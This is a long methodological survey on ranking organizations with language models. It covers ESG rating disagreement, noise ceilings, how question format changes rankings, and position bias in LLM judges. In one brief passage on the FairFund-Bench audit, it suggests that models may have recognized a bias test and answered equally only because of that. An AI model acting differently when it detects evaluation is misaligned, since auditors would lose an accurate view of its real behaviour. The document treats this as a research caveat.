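Some of the best evidence on how far experts agree comes from environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For governance alone, the average was 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99. *ESG Integration into Corporate Strategy Value Realization* (2025) cites a lower average ESG correlation, about 0.45, for seven agencies that rated large American companies from 2010 to 2017.

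A model whose ranking correlates at 0.5 with one agency's ratings therefore agrees with that agency about as well as a typical competitor does.

Only part of this disagreement is noise. Berg and colleagues attribute 38% of it to agencies including different topics, 6% to the weights they give those topics, and 56% to measuring the same topic in different ways. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Some agencies also aim to measure different things. According to *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026), Sustainalytics reports the risk a company has left unmanaged, while LSEG scores companies relative to their peers.

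The choice of agency can change a study's conclusions. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) measured the gap between what 200 large European companies disclosed about the environment and how much they emitted. Companies in flagship stock indexes had wider gaps when disclosure was measured with CDP's climate score, but not when it was measured with LSEG's environmental score for the same companies. Companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps with either score. A model could likewise look biased against one group of companies when compared with CDP and unbiased when compared with LSEG.

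### What noise does to a correlation

Random variation in either the model's ranking or the experts' ranking lowers the correlation between them, even if the underlying rankings agree. This effect is called attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for it in 1904.

The derivation treats every score as a stable part plus a random error. For the model, X = T + e, where T is the average score that a charity would get over endless repeats of the prompt. For the experts, Y = U + f, with U and f defined in the same way. If the errors have nothing to do with the stable parts, the variances add up:

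Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(e)

The reliability of the model's scores is the stable share of their variance:

r_X = Var(T) / Var(X)

This is also the expected correlation between two separate runs, so a researcher can estimate it by running the prompt twice. The experts' reliability, r_Y, is Var(U)/Var(Y).

If the two errors are also unrelated to each other, they add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). But they do increase the variances by which a correlation divides:

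observed correlation = Cov(T, U) / √(Var(X) × Var(Y))

Replacing Var(X) with Var(T)/r_X and Var(Y) with Var(U)/r_Y gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_X × r_Y)

Suppose the true correlation between the model and the experts is 0.9, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the model and 0.8 for the experts. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.67. Someone who saw only the 0.67 would think the model and the experts disagree much more than they do.

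The noise ceiling is the correlation we would measure if the true correlation were 1. Here it is √0.56, or 0.75, and dividing 0.67 by 0.75 gives the true correlation of 0.9.

The ceiling on a model's correlation with an expert can be higher than the correlation between two experts. In Sandström and Thelwall's study, described earlier, grant reviewers' scores correlated at only about 0.6. A model with no random error that captured exactly what the reviewers had in common could correlate with a single reviewer at √0.6, or about 0.77.

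### Raising the ceiling

Averaging several runs makes the model's ranking more reliable, because the random errors partly cancel. If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the numbers from the example, this gives:

| Runs averaged | Model's reliability | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
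| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

After 20 runs, nearly all the remaining noise is in the experts' ranking, and only adding more experts can reduce it. If six ESG agencies correlate at 0.54 on average, the formula gives their combined rating a reliability of 0.88. For a model with a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.70 with a single agency and 0.89 with the average of all six.

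The same reasoning applies to averages across models. Boustanifar and Mansouri estimate that the average of their seven models has a reliability of 0.84 for ranking calls but only 0.49 for the share of specific words.

Averaging answers to a repeated prompt removes only random variation, however. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) averaged 100 answers per question from each of ten models. The models rated the financial importance of environmental and social issues at 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, while human fund managers had given 2.29. Random variation can't plausibly explain that gap. But every prompt in this survey also told the model to answer as a fund manager, and if that instruction shifted all the answers, averaging them would not remove the shift.

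### When the formula goes wrong

The hardest choice is what counts as a repeat. An agency that rated the same companies again by its own method might reproduce its ratings almost exactly, which would put its reliability near 1. The correlation between agencies is much lower, at 0.54, because they also use different methods. MSCI's own reliability is the right figure for testing whether a model agrees with MSCI. The 0.54 figure is more suitable for testing agreement with ESG experts in general, but using it means counting the agencies' different criteria as noise.

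That second use is common. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) treats each ESG score as a company's true performance plus noise, and uses the other agencies' scores to correct for the noise. It estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of the score. The correction more than doubled the estimated relationship between ESG scores and stock returns.

Errors also need to be independent, but a model's errors may be related to an expert's. The model has probably read some of the same news reports as the experts, and perhaps their ranking too. If both overrate a famous charity for the same reason, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the ceiling can even give a "true" correlation above 1. Expert errors also have patterns. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in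 others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category.

Reliability depends on how much the organizations' stable scores differ, as well as on the model. Suppose the random error has a variance of 1. If the stable scores of a group of charities have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the stable scores of a few excellent charities have a variance of 0.5, it is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. An estimate from a broad sample would therefore be far too high for GiveWell's four recommended charities.

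The formula is only approximate for ranks. A charity can't move up a list without pushing another down, so the errors aren't independent, and the charity in first place can only move down. These problems have little effect on Spearman's rho in long lists. If the scores in the worked example follow bell curves, the observed rho is 0.66, and the formula, applied to the corresponding rank correlations, gives 0.65. The formula is much less accurate for Kendall's tau, giving 0.38 when the correct value is 0.47.

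Reliability estimates are also imprecise when lists are short. If two runs of a prompt with 20 charities correlate at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the model's reliability runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.87. Even if the experts' reliability is known to be 0.8, the ceiling on the model's correlation with the experts could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.84, so any check of whether the model differs from the experts should use a range for the ceiling.

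## Do scores, pairwise choices and ordered lists give the same ranking?

A ranking from numeric scores and one from pairwise choices will probably differ a little even if the format has no effect, because both contain random variation. A format effect would lower their correlation below the noise ceiling, which is the correlation expected if random variation were the only source of disagreement. If the ceiling is 0.9, a correlation of 0.87 suggests that the format has almost no effect, while a correlation of 0.5 suggests a large one.

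Few experiments test organizations in two formats, and those that do seldom measure this ceiling. The closest ones cover companies and universities. Larger experiments on requests for aid and search results help show when the format matters.

### Climate answers from 1,416 companies

Chuang and colleagues used CDP data from 2022 on 1,416 European companies that had described their emissions targets, including 147 on the A List. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each company's answers from 1 to 5, and the company's score was the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. Pairwise comparisons cost more, so the researchers limited them to the 147 A List companies and 147 others drawn at random. The model compared each of these companies with 24 random companies, and the company's score was its expected share of wins.

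The researchers then used three measures of how well each format separated listed from unlisted companies. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the shares of each group scoring above it. Total variation distance is the share of one group's scores that doesn't overlap with the other's. The earth mover's distance is roughly how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, as a share of the scale. For all three, 0 means no separation.

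| Format and prompt | Total variation | KS | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, no example | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Scores, one example | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Scores, two examples | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise, answer only | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Pairwise, explanation first | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

In Chuang and colleagues' tests, neither ratings nor pairwise comparisons were better for someone who only wants a ranking. The best prompt of each kind did equally well on the KS statistic, which depends only on the order of the scores. Chuang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison works better, but their clearest evidence is the earth mover's distance, which grows whenever scores spread out. The pairwise scores were spread across the whole scale, while the ratings bunched around 3 and 4.

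Two formats can separate the groups equally well and still rank individual companies differently. The squared correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.70 (a correlation of 0.84). If both sets followed bell curves, the formats would put about 18% of company pairs in opposite orders.

Much of the unshared 30% may have nothing to do with the companies, so that reading is probably too pessimistic. If the model's true win rates ran evenly from 0 to 100%, the random choice of 24 opponents for each company could lower the squared correlation from 1 to about 0.92. Tied scores could lower it more. If half of the companies scored exactly 3 and the other half exactly 4, the squared correlation with the true win rates could not exceed 0.75, even if the two formats never put a pair in opposite orders. Together, the two effects would lower it to 0.69. The real ratings had more than two levels,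 so this doesn't prove that the formats agreed, but a squared correlation of 0.70 is compatible with very little real disagreement.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers of 100 unlisted companies to make them sound greener. When it was allowed to invent facts, the average rating rose by 0.63 points and the average win rate by 13.6 percentage points. Each increase is about 15% of its scale, so the rewriting had a similar effect in both formats. The squared correlation between the formats fell to 0.63 on the rewritten answers, partly because the ratings were even more concentrated between 3 and 4.

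These results come from one small model that was given text written by the companies themselves. Rankings based on names alone could depend more on the question format.

### Universities, listed directly or scored by criteria

*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* had two models reorder the top ten universities from QS and from US News. Qwen-2.5 moved Cambridge from first place to last.

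In the direct format, the model wrote an ordered list. The alternative was the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty published in 1980. The model first proposes criteria, such as research output. It then compares the criteria in pairs, saying how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9, and converts these judgments into weights. Finally, it scores every university on every criterion and adds up:

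total score = Σ (weight of criterion × university's score on that criterion)

The pairwise comparisons are therefore between criteria, not universities. The method also requires the model to define "best", so it changes more than the format.

Counting pairs in the printed lists gives these values of Kendall's tau:

| Model and list | Direct vs. weighted | Direct vs. published | Weighted vs. published |
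|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, QS | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini, US News | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5, QS | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5, US News | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

(The study gives 0.60 for the last figure, but its printed lists yield 0.51.)

In three of the four rows, the two methods agree with each other more than either agrees with the published ranking. For example, QS puts Imperial College London second, but the models' four lists put it between sixth and eighth. QS puts Caltech tenth, but the models put it between third and seventh. The choice of method therefore probably doesn't explain these two gaps. The models may have used different criteria from QS, because they picked their own in the weighted method.

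Cambridge accounts for nine of the 19 reversed pairs in the fourth row, where tau is only 0.16. Without Cambridge, tau rises to 0.44. Cambridge's fall may have been chance, because the temperature was 0.7 and each method produced only one list. All ten universities are among the world's most highly ranked, so the model may not distinguish clearly between many of them.

### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

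Questions with a factual answer allow a stricter test. A model that gives one university's enrollment as 24,000 and another's as 12,000 should pick the first when asked which has more students.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models for numerical estimates and for the corresponding pairwise choices. The questions covered ten topics, including the enrollment of 1,000 universities, the length of rivers and the population of cities. The models' choices often contradicted their estimates. Rankings based on the estimates were consistently more accurate than the direct choices, and the smallest models' choices were barely better than chance.

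The order of the names had the largest effect on the choices, but the models also favored the more famous item. Fame is often a reasonable clue to size, since large universities tend to be better known. To separate fame from size, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions in which the more famous item was the larger one exactly half the time. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more famous item was the correct answer. For the smallest models, a simple formula that used only name order, fame and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

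A famous charity might gain from pairwise comparison in the same way. If the Red Cross ranks higher in pairwise choices than in separate scores, its fame is one possible reason.

Larger models' choices contradicted their own numbers more often when the two estimates were close, while small models' choices did so about as often whatever the gap. Lehmann and colleagues compared the choices that followed the model's numbers with those that followed the surface clues. In models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), the gap between the two estimates was up to about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the choice followed the numbers. In models with about a billion parameters, it was hardly larger.

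Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models' choices by 5–9 percentage points and the consistency of those choices with the models' own numbers by nearly as much. Contradictions remained, and in some cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it.

The study probably exaggerates the advantage of asking for numbers somewhat. The researchers kept the most confident of three numeric answers but counted the choices from all 12 versions of each pairwise question. When an answer contained several numbers, they used the one closest to the truth. The models are also small by current standards. Enrollment is an easy case because a model may have read the exact figure, while it may have no figure for how many lives an obscure charity saves per dollar.

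### Aid requests that models rate, rank or fund

The broadest test of formats concerns people rather than organizations. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education and gave them to 14 models. In each request, the name suggested the person's race and gender, and one paragraph explained why the person needed money. In the rent requests, for example, one person lost a job after months of weak sales, another quit hoping to find something better, and a third missed too many shifts because of drinking.

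Each model rated single requests from 1 to 5 by priority, ranked groups of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in such groups.

The ratings slightly favored minority applicants, but the rankings placed Asian and Hispanic applicants below White ones. Compared with requests under White names, those under Black names were rated 0.09 points higher, those under Hispanic names 0.06 and those under Asian names 0.05. In the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 places lower than White names and Hispanic names 0.044 places lower, while Black names did no better or worse. Whether an auditor reported a bias for or against Asian applicants would therefore depend on which method they used.

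Both effects are tiny. Losing 0.067 places amounts to dropping one place about once in every 15 lists. Only the Asian effect clearly changes direction between the ratings and the rankings, because the 95% confidence interval for the Hispanic ranking effect includes zero. Even for the Asian effect, the interval in the ratings starts at 0.005 points, barely above zero.

Results on the third task depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, nearly all models gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each applicant a different story, balanced across groups so that the effect of the names could still be estimated. The median share of equal splits fell from 100% to 2% for race and to 28% for gender. The average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121, which is still only about 5% of the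 $2,500 that each of four applicants would get in an equal split.

Some of that increase may be noise. The figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation raises them, and amounts vary much more when the stories differ. Still, the equal splits show that an obvious test can miss differences that a realistic one would reveal. The models may have recognized a test of bias, or they may have treated identical requests equally, as they should. Similarly, if a model rates two identical charity descriptions equally under different names, the names could still affect an ordinary ranking.

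The stated cause of need had much larger effects. On average, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choice had caused it, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatized cause, those taking steps to recover received $795 more than those who weren't. These differences held across models and all three tasks. Models rarely split the money equally, even when the requests differed only in the cause (the median rate was 3%).

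So changing the format could reverse an effect of a few hundredths of a rating point, but it didn't reverse effects of hundreds of dollars. Lukk argues that this helps explain why earlier audits of the same models contradicted one another. In one audit Lukk cites, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that two models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but suggested lower salaries for women when considering one candidate at a time. That audit changed both the question and the format, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

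### Scores and lists in search ranking

Search engines can use language models to sort documents by relevance. Researchers had mostly concluded that this works better when the model orders a list than when it scores each document separately. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, suspected that scoring had done badly because earlier studies allowed too few possible scores, often just "relevant" and "not relevant".

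One study compared scores with ordered lists, using four large models on ten public collections of search queries. It measured quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten and equals 1 for a perfect order. Averaged over the ten collections, GPT-4o reached 0.53 with two possible scores, 0.57 with 11 and 0.58 with ordered lists. Most of the apparent advantage of lists therefore came from comparing them with a coarse scale. Lists were significantly better than 11-point scores in only nine of the 40 combinations of model and collection, all in the same three collections.

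The result was different for a new collection of American tax documents, which experts had labeled for relevance after the models' training cutoff. Lists were significantly better there in nearly every comparison, although the advantage was small for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Godfrey and colleagues point out that the models may have been trained on the public collections, which would make the two formats look more alike because a model can give memorized answers in any format. Similarly, if GiveWell's list of top charities appears many times in a model's training data, the model may reproduce it in scores, pairwise choices and ordered lists alike. Agreement between formats makes it less likely that the format produced the ranking, but it doesn't show that the model assessed the organizations.

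These results also measure how closely each ranking matches the human labels, not how closely the rankings match each other. Two rankings can match the labels equally well and still differ because they contain different errors.

### Why the format can change the order

People's preferences also depend on how someone asks about them, which psychologists have studied for more than 50 years. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, one with a high probability of winning and the other with a larger prize. An example would be a 90% chance of $4 against a 30% chance of $13. Participants chose the bet they preferred and later put a price on each bet separately. They often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

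Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for the risk, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less than it does in pricing.

Setting a price differs from choosing because the answer is an amount of money and because people see one bet at a time. Hsee (1996) studied the second difference in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. When people judge an option alone, they rely on features that are easy to judge alone, even if other features matter more. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and one with 10,000 entries that looks new. People who saw both valued the larger one more, but people who saw only one valued the intact one more, because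 few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones, but again only when they saw one set at a time.

The same could happen with two invented charities. The Vitamin Fund saves a life for $4,000 and spends 20% of its income on overhead. The Well Fund needs $8,000 per life but spends only 5% on overhead. A model that scores the Well Fund alone may not be able to judge whether $8,000 per life is a good price, but 5% overhead sounds impressive. A model that compares the two charities can see that the Well Fund spends twice as much to save a life.

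A little arithmetic shows when this would reverse a ranking. Suppose the model's overall judgment is a weighted average of two scores, with weight w on cost-effectiveness and 1 − w on low overhead:

| Charity | Cost-effectiveness | Low overhead | Overall, w = 0.5 | Overall, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Fund | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Vitamin Fund | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Well Fund | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

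The Vitamin Fund leads by 3 points on cost-effectiveness and trails by 5 on overhead, so it ranks higher when the weight on cost-effectiveness, w, is above 0.625 (from 3w > 5(1 − w)). A format that raises w from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the order of the two funds. The Net Fund stays first at any weight between 0 and 1 because neither of the others beats it on either score.

Language models do respond differently to seeing things alone and together. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts of money, on a scale from −50 to 50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts both one per prompt and all in one prompt. The researchers described the strength of the ratings with the formula

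rating = β × amount^ρ

The formula makes the rating proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ, so doubling the amount doubles the rating when ρ is 1 and hardly changes it when ρ is close to 0. For amounts rated alone, ρ was about 0.16–0.20, and for amounts rated together, it was 0.87–0.98. The largest amount, £12, was 60 times the smallest, 20 pence. Under the formula, the rating of £12 is 2.3 times that of 20 pence if ρ is 0.2, and 55 times if ρ is 0.98.

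This curve alone doesn't change the order, since a larger prize still gets a higher rating. But it brings the ratings of large amounts closer together, so rounding or random variation can more easily swap them. Kimi K2.5 did reverse one small difference. It rated a £1 gain about 3.1 points more strongly than a £1 loss when each was shown separately, but about 1.4 points less strongly when all the amounts were shown together.

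Marks and Vollberg also had the model rate one amount at a time with its earlier ratings in context. The results fell in between, with ρ at 0.34–0.56. Scoring 20 charities one after another in a single conversation therefore differs from scoring each in a new one.

The experiment shows that a score can depend on what else is in the prompt. It can't show that models shift weight between features as people do, because each outcome had only one feature, an amount of money. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to check whether ordered lists also depend on the other options. A model ranks A, B and C, and then A, B and D. If A and B swap places, the third option has changed a preference it should not affect. A researcher could do the same with charities by replacing one name on the list and checking whether any of the others change order.

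### How large a difference has to be

The evidence suggests that large differences usually remain when the format changes, but small ones may reverse. The larger models that Lehmann and colleagues tested chose in line with their own numbers more often when those numbers were far apart. The large effects that Lukk found held across tasks, while some of the small ones changed direction.

How large is large enough depends on how well the formats agree. Suppose that the scores from two formats follow bell curves and correlate at r. If one organization leads another by d standard deviations in the first format, its expected lead in the second is r × d, and the actual lead varies around this with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). That gives the following chances that the second format reverses the pair:

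| Lead in the first format (standard deviations) | Chance of reversal if r = 0.84 | Chance of reversal if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% |
| 1 | 14% | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% |

The first correlation is the one Chuang and colleagues found for companies. In a list of 20 charities whose scores follow a bell curve, adjacent charities near the middle are only about 0.13 standard deviations apart, so another format would reverse them nearly half the time. The first and last are about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so another format would be very unlikely to reverse them. Random variation between runs contributes to these chances, so averaging several runs in each format would lower them.

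The rule applies to differences in overall judgment, not in a single feature. One dictionary had twice as many entries as the other, and people's preference still reversed. Two charities with very different strengths can be close overall, and a format that changes how much each strength counts can then reverse their order.

The number of places between two organizations in a ranking is also not a good measure of how far apart they are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) examines pairwise choices that three models made to set priorities among homeless people, and counts how often the choices among three people contradict one another. These contradictions occurred about as often in longer lists as in shorter ones. If everyone in a ranking were equally far from the next person, they should have become rarer, because most people in a long list would be many places apart and so easy to tell apart.

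One reason could be that models make mistakes even when the difference is large. Another is that adding people to a list puts them closer together without making the best and worst cases more extreme. Ten places in a list of several hundred may then be a smaller difference than one place in a list of six. The gap in scores or Bradley–Terry strengths is a better guide than the gap in ranks to whether a lead is likely to hold in another format.

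## How much does the order in which organizations are shown matter?

A researcher who asks "Which saves more lives per dollar, the Net Fund or the Vitamin Fund?" has to name one fund first. A change in the answer caused only by where an organization appears in the prompt is called a position effect. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, the order of the names affected the models' choices more than fame did. Most other experiments on position effects use texts, films or books instead of organizations.

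### Flip rate and lean

Researchers usually look for a position effect by asking about each pair of organizations twice and swapping the names the second time. If the pair is the Net Fund and the Vitamin Fund, the model may pick the same fund both times. It may also pick whichever name comes first both times, or whichever comes second, so that the winner changes with the order.

Let F be the share of pairs in which the model picks the first name both times, and S the share in which it picks the second name both times. Then

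flip rate = F + S

lean toward the first name = (F − S) / 2

The lean is how far the first name's share of all answers exceeds 50%. If F and S are both large and about equal, a model has a high flip rate but no lean.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured both quantities. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian at nearly equal lengths, and four models judged the summaries in pairs. Each judge had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs, once with the article above the two summaries and once with the article below them. These are the results, rounded:

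| Judge | Article | First twice (F) | Second twice (S) | Flip rate | Lean toward first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 52% | 1% | 53% | +25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 7% | 26% | 33% | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 11% | 17% | 28% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | below | 10% | 36% | 46% | −12.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 15% | 12% | 27% | +1.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 8% | 40% | 49% | −15.9 |
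| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 19% | 6% | 25% | +6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 11% | 12% | 24% | −0.5 |

GPT-OSS-120b flipped on about a quarter of the pairs in both layouts, but it barely favored either position when the article was below the summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on more than half the pairs when the article came first, nearly always favoring the first summary, and it leaned toward the second when the article was below. In seven of the eight rows, the judges favored the summary next to the article. In a prompt about charities, placing a paragraph that defines "lives saved per dollar" before or after the names could have a similar effect.

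### The position term

A small addition to the Bradley–Terry model covers position effects. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so even chances give 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that one organization beats another equal the difference between the logarithms of their strengths. The extended model adds a position term, b:

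log-odds that the first-named organization wins = s(first) − s(second) + b

Here s is the logarithm of an organization's strength. A positive b favors the first name and a negative b the second.

Say the Net Fund leads the Vitamin Fund by 0.4, and b is 1.0.

| | Log-odds that the Net Fund wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Net Fund named first | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Net Fund named second | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 35% |
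| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 60% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.32 | 58% |

Averaging the two log-odds, 1.4 and −0.6, cancels the position term b and recovers the lead of 0.4. Half their difference, (1.4 + 0.6)/2, gives b = 1.0. Averaging the probabilities instead pulls the result toward 50%. The error is small here, but if b were 3.0, the average probability would be 52% instead of 60%.

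A researcher who asks in only one order sees either 80% or 35% and can't tell how much of that figure is due to position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result and uses it to estimate the position term for three models that judged news summaries in both orders. Converted to the scale used here, b was −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though DeepSeek's lean was small enough that it could be zero. If two summaries were equally good and the model picked a winner, the one shown first would win 45%, 24% and 1% of the time, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever was shown first in both orders for just one. The models differ so much that a correction estimated for one won't work for another.

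### What alphabetical order does to a ranking

A script that reads names from a spreadsheet may put every pair in alphabetical order. We can work out the effect by giving the six invented charities log strengths that fall in steps of 0.4, in the evaluator's order, and keeping b at 1.0. Each charity is compared with the other five, and the alphabetically earlier name always comes first.

| Charity | Log strength | True rank | Expected wins out of 5 | Resulting rank |
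|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Fund | 2.0 | 1 | 4.44 | 1 |
| School Fund | 0.4 | 5 | 2.52 | 4 |
| Shelter Fund | 0.0 | 6 | 1.60 | 5 |
| Vaccine Fund | 1.2 | 3 | 2.59 | 3 |
| Vitamin Fund | 1.6 | 2 | 2.61 | 2 |
| Well Fund | 0.8 | 4 | 1.24 | 6 |

The Well Fund is shown second in all five of its comparisons and drops from fourth place to last. The Vitamin, Vaccine and School Funds end up with almost equal estimated strengths, although their true strengths differ a lot. Kendall's tau with the true order is 0.73 instead of 1, entirely because each pair is shown in alphabetical order.

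One of the few large tests that used organizations' names showed each of its 347,801 pairs in only one order. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven political-science studies with newer models, including JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. In one of the studies, the models decided which of two named European political parties was more right-wing. JEV's scale correlated with expert placements at 0.877 on average, so position can't have dominated the answers. But with only one order per pair, we can't tell whether a bias toward the first or second name explains part of the remaining gap between JEV and the experts.

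### Close calls and clear ones

Denney and DiGiuseppe did use both orders in another of the studies. JEV compared pairs of survey answers about how interest rates work and picked the more knowledgeable answer in each pair. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs, with a slight average lean toward the second answer (0.036 on the probability scale). In a similar task about the US debt ceiling, the winner changed in 8.5% of pairs, but the average lean was close to zero (0.003).

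The flips were far from evenly spread:

| JEV's probability for its choice | Pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

(The probability can be below 0.50 because JEV could also answer "equal".) The least certain fifth of the pairs produced 84% of the flips. A position term would produce this pattern because it shifts the log-odds of every pair by the same amount, which changes the likely winner only when the two strengths are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for economic choices, where position mattered mostly when the model valued the two options about equally.

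A flip rate depends on both the model and the pairs it compares. In *Maya a1* (2026), reordering the options changed at most 2.4% of a recent open model's answers when the right answer was clear, as in classifying the sentiment of a text. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study had the same source and length, so many of the pairs were probably close in quality. The pairs that flipped were worded only slightly more alike than the others (similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868), but similarly worded texts can still differ in quality. If close pairs flip more often, ten elite universities should produce more flips than ten universities picked at random.

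The effect of order also depends on the model. The two largest models tested in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, were much more stable on multiple-choice questions than smaller ones. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had eight models judge advertisements, GPT-5.4 was the only one without a clear lean in either of two test conditions. Most of the others favored the version shown second, and Llama 4 Maverick favored the one shown first. Many of the judges in the other experiments are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the best current models may have lower flip rates.

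Some flips happen by chance, not because the order changed. If a model picks the Net Fund with a probability of 60% wherever its name appears, its answers to the two orders will disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, just as often as if it were asked twice in the same order. For two of the three closed models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options of exam questions changed answers about as often as repeating the question did. But when Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV 493 requests a second time without changing them, the winner stayed the same in 98.6% of cases, so chance explains only a small part of JEV's 8.8%.

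### Ordered lists and lists of scores

When a model ranks a whole list in one prompt, the order in which the items are shown can change the ranking. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models rank films and books for users with known tastes, and shuffled each list 20 times. They took the rankings from the models' token probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and only the shuffling could change it. For lists of 25, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two shuffles was 0.58–0.70, depending on the model and the collection, which means that the two rankings put 15–21% of pairs in opposite orders on average.

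Removing the lean is not enough to make rankings of a list consistent. One of the smaller models placed items from the start of the prompt in its top five less often than later ones. A correction method called STELLA gave every position a similar chance of a top-five place. But with STELLA, the average tau between shuffles was only 0.06–0.12, so the rankings of the same items barely agreed. The order of the prompt still largely determined which film came first.

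Order may matter even when a prompt names only one charity, because many scoring prompts list what each score means, and that list has an order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score texts from 1 to 5, with the five descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared equally often in each place, so without a position effect every place would get 20% of the choices. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B chose each place close to 20% of the time.

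The order of the descriptions also affected which text won. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts for each prompt by their average over ten scores, once varying the order of the descriptions and once repeating the usual order. The top candidate differed between the two rankings in 15–41% of prompts, depending on the model and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no lean, it differed in 21–38%. Ties may account for some of these differences, because repeating a prompt ten times at temperature zero gives nearly the same whole-number score each time.

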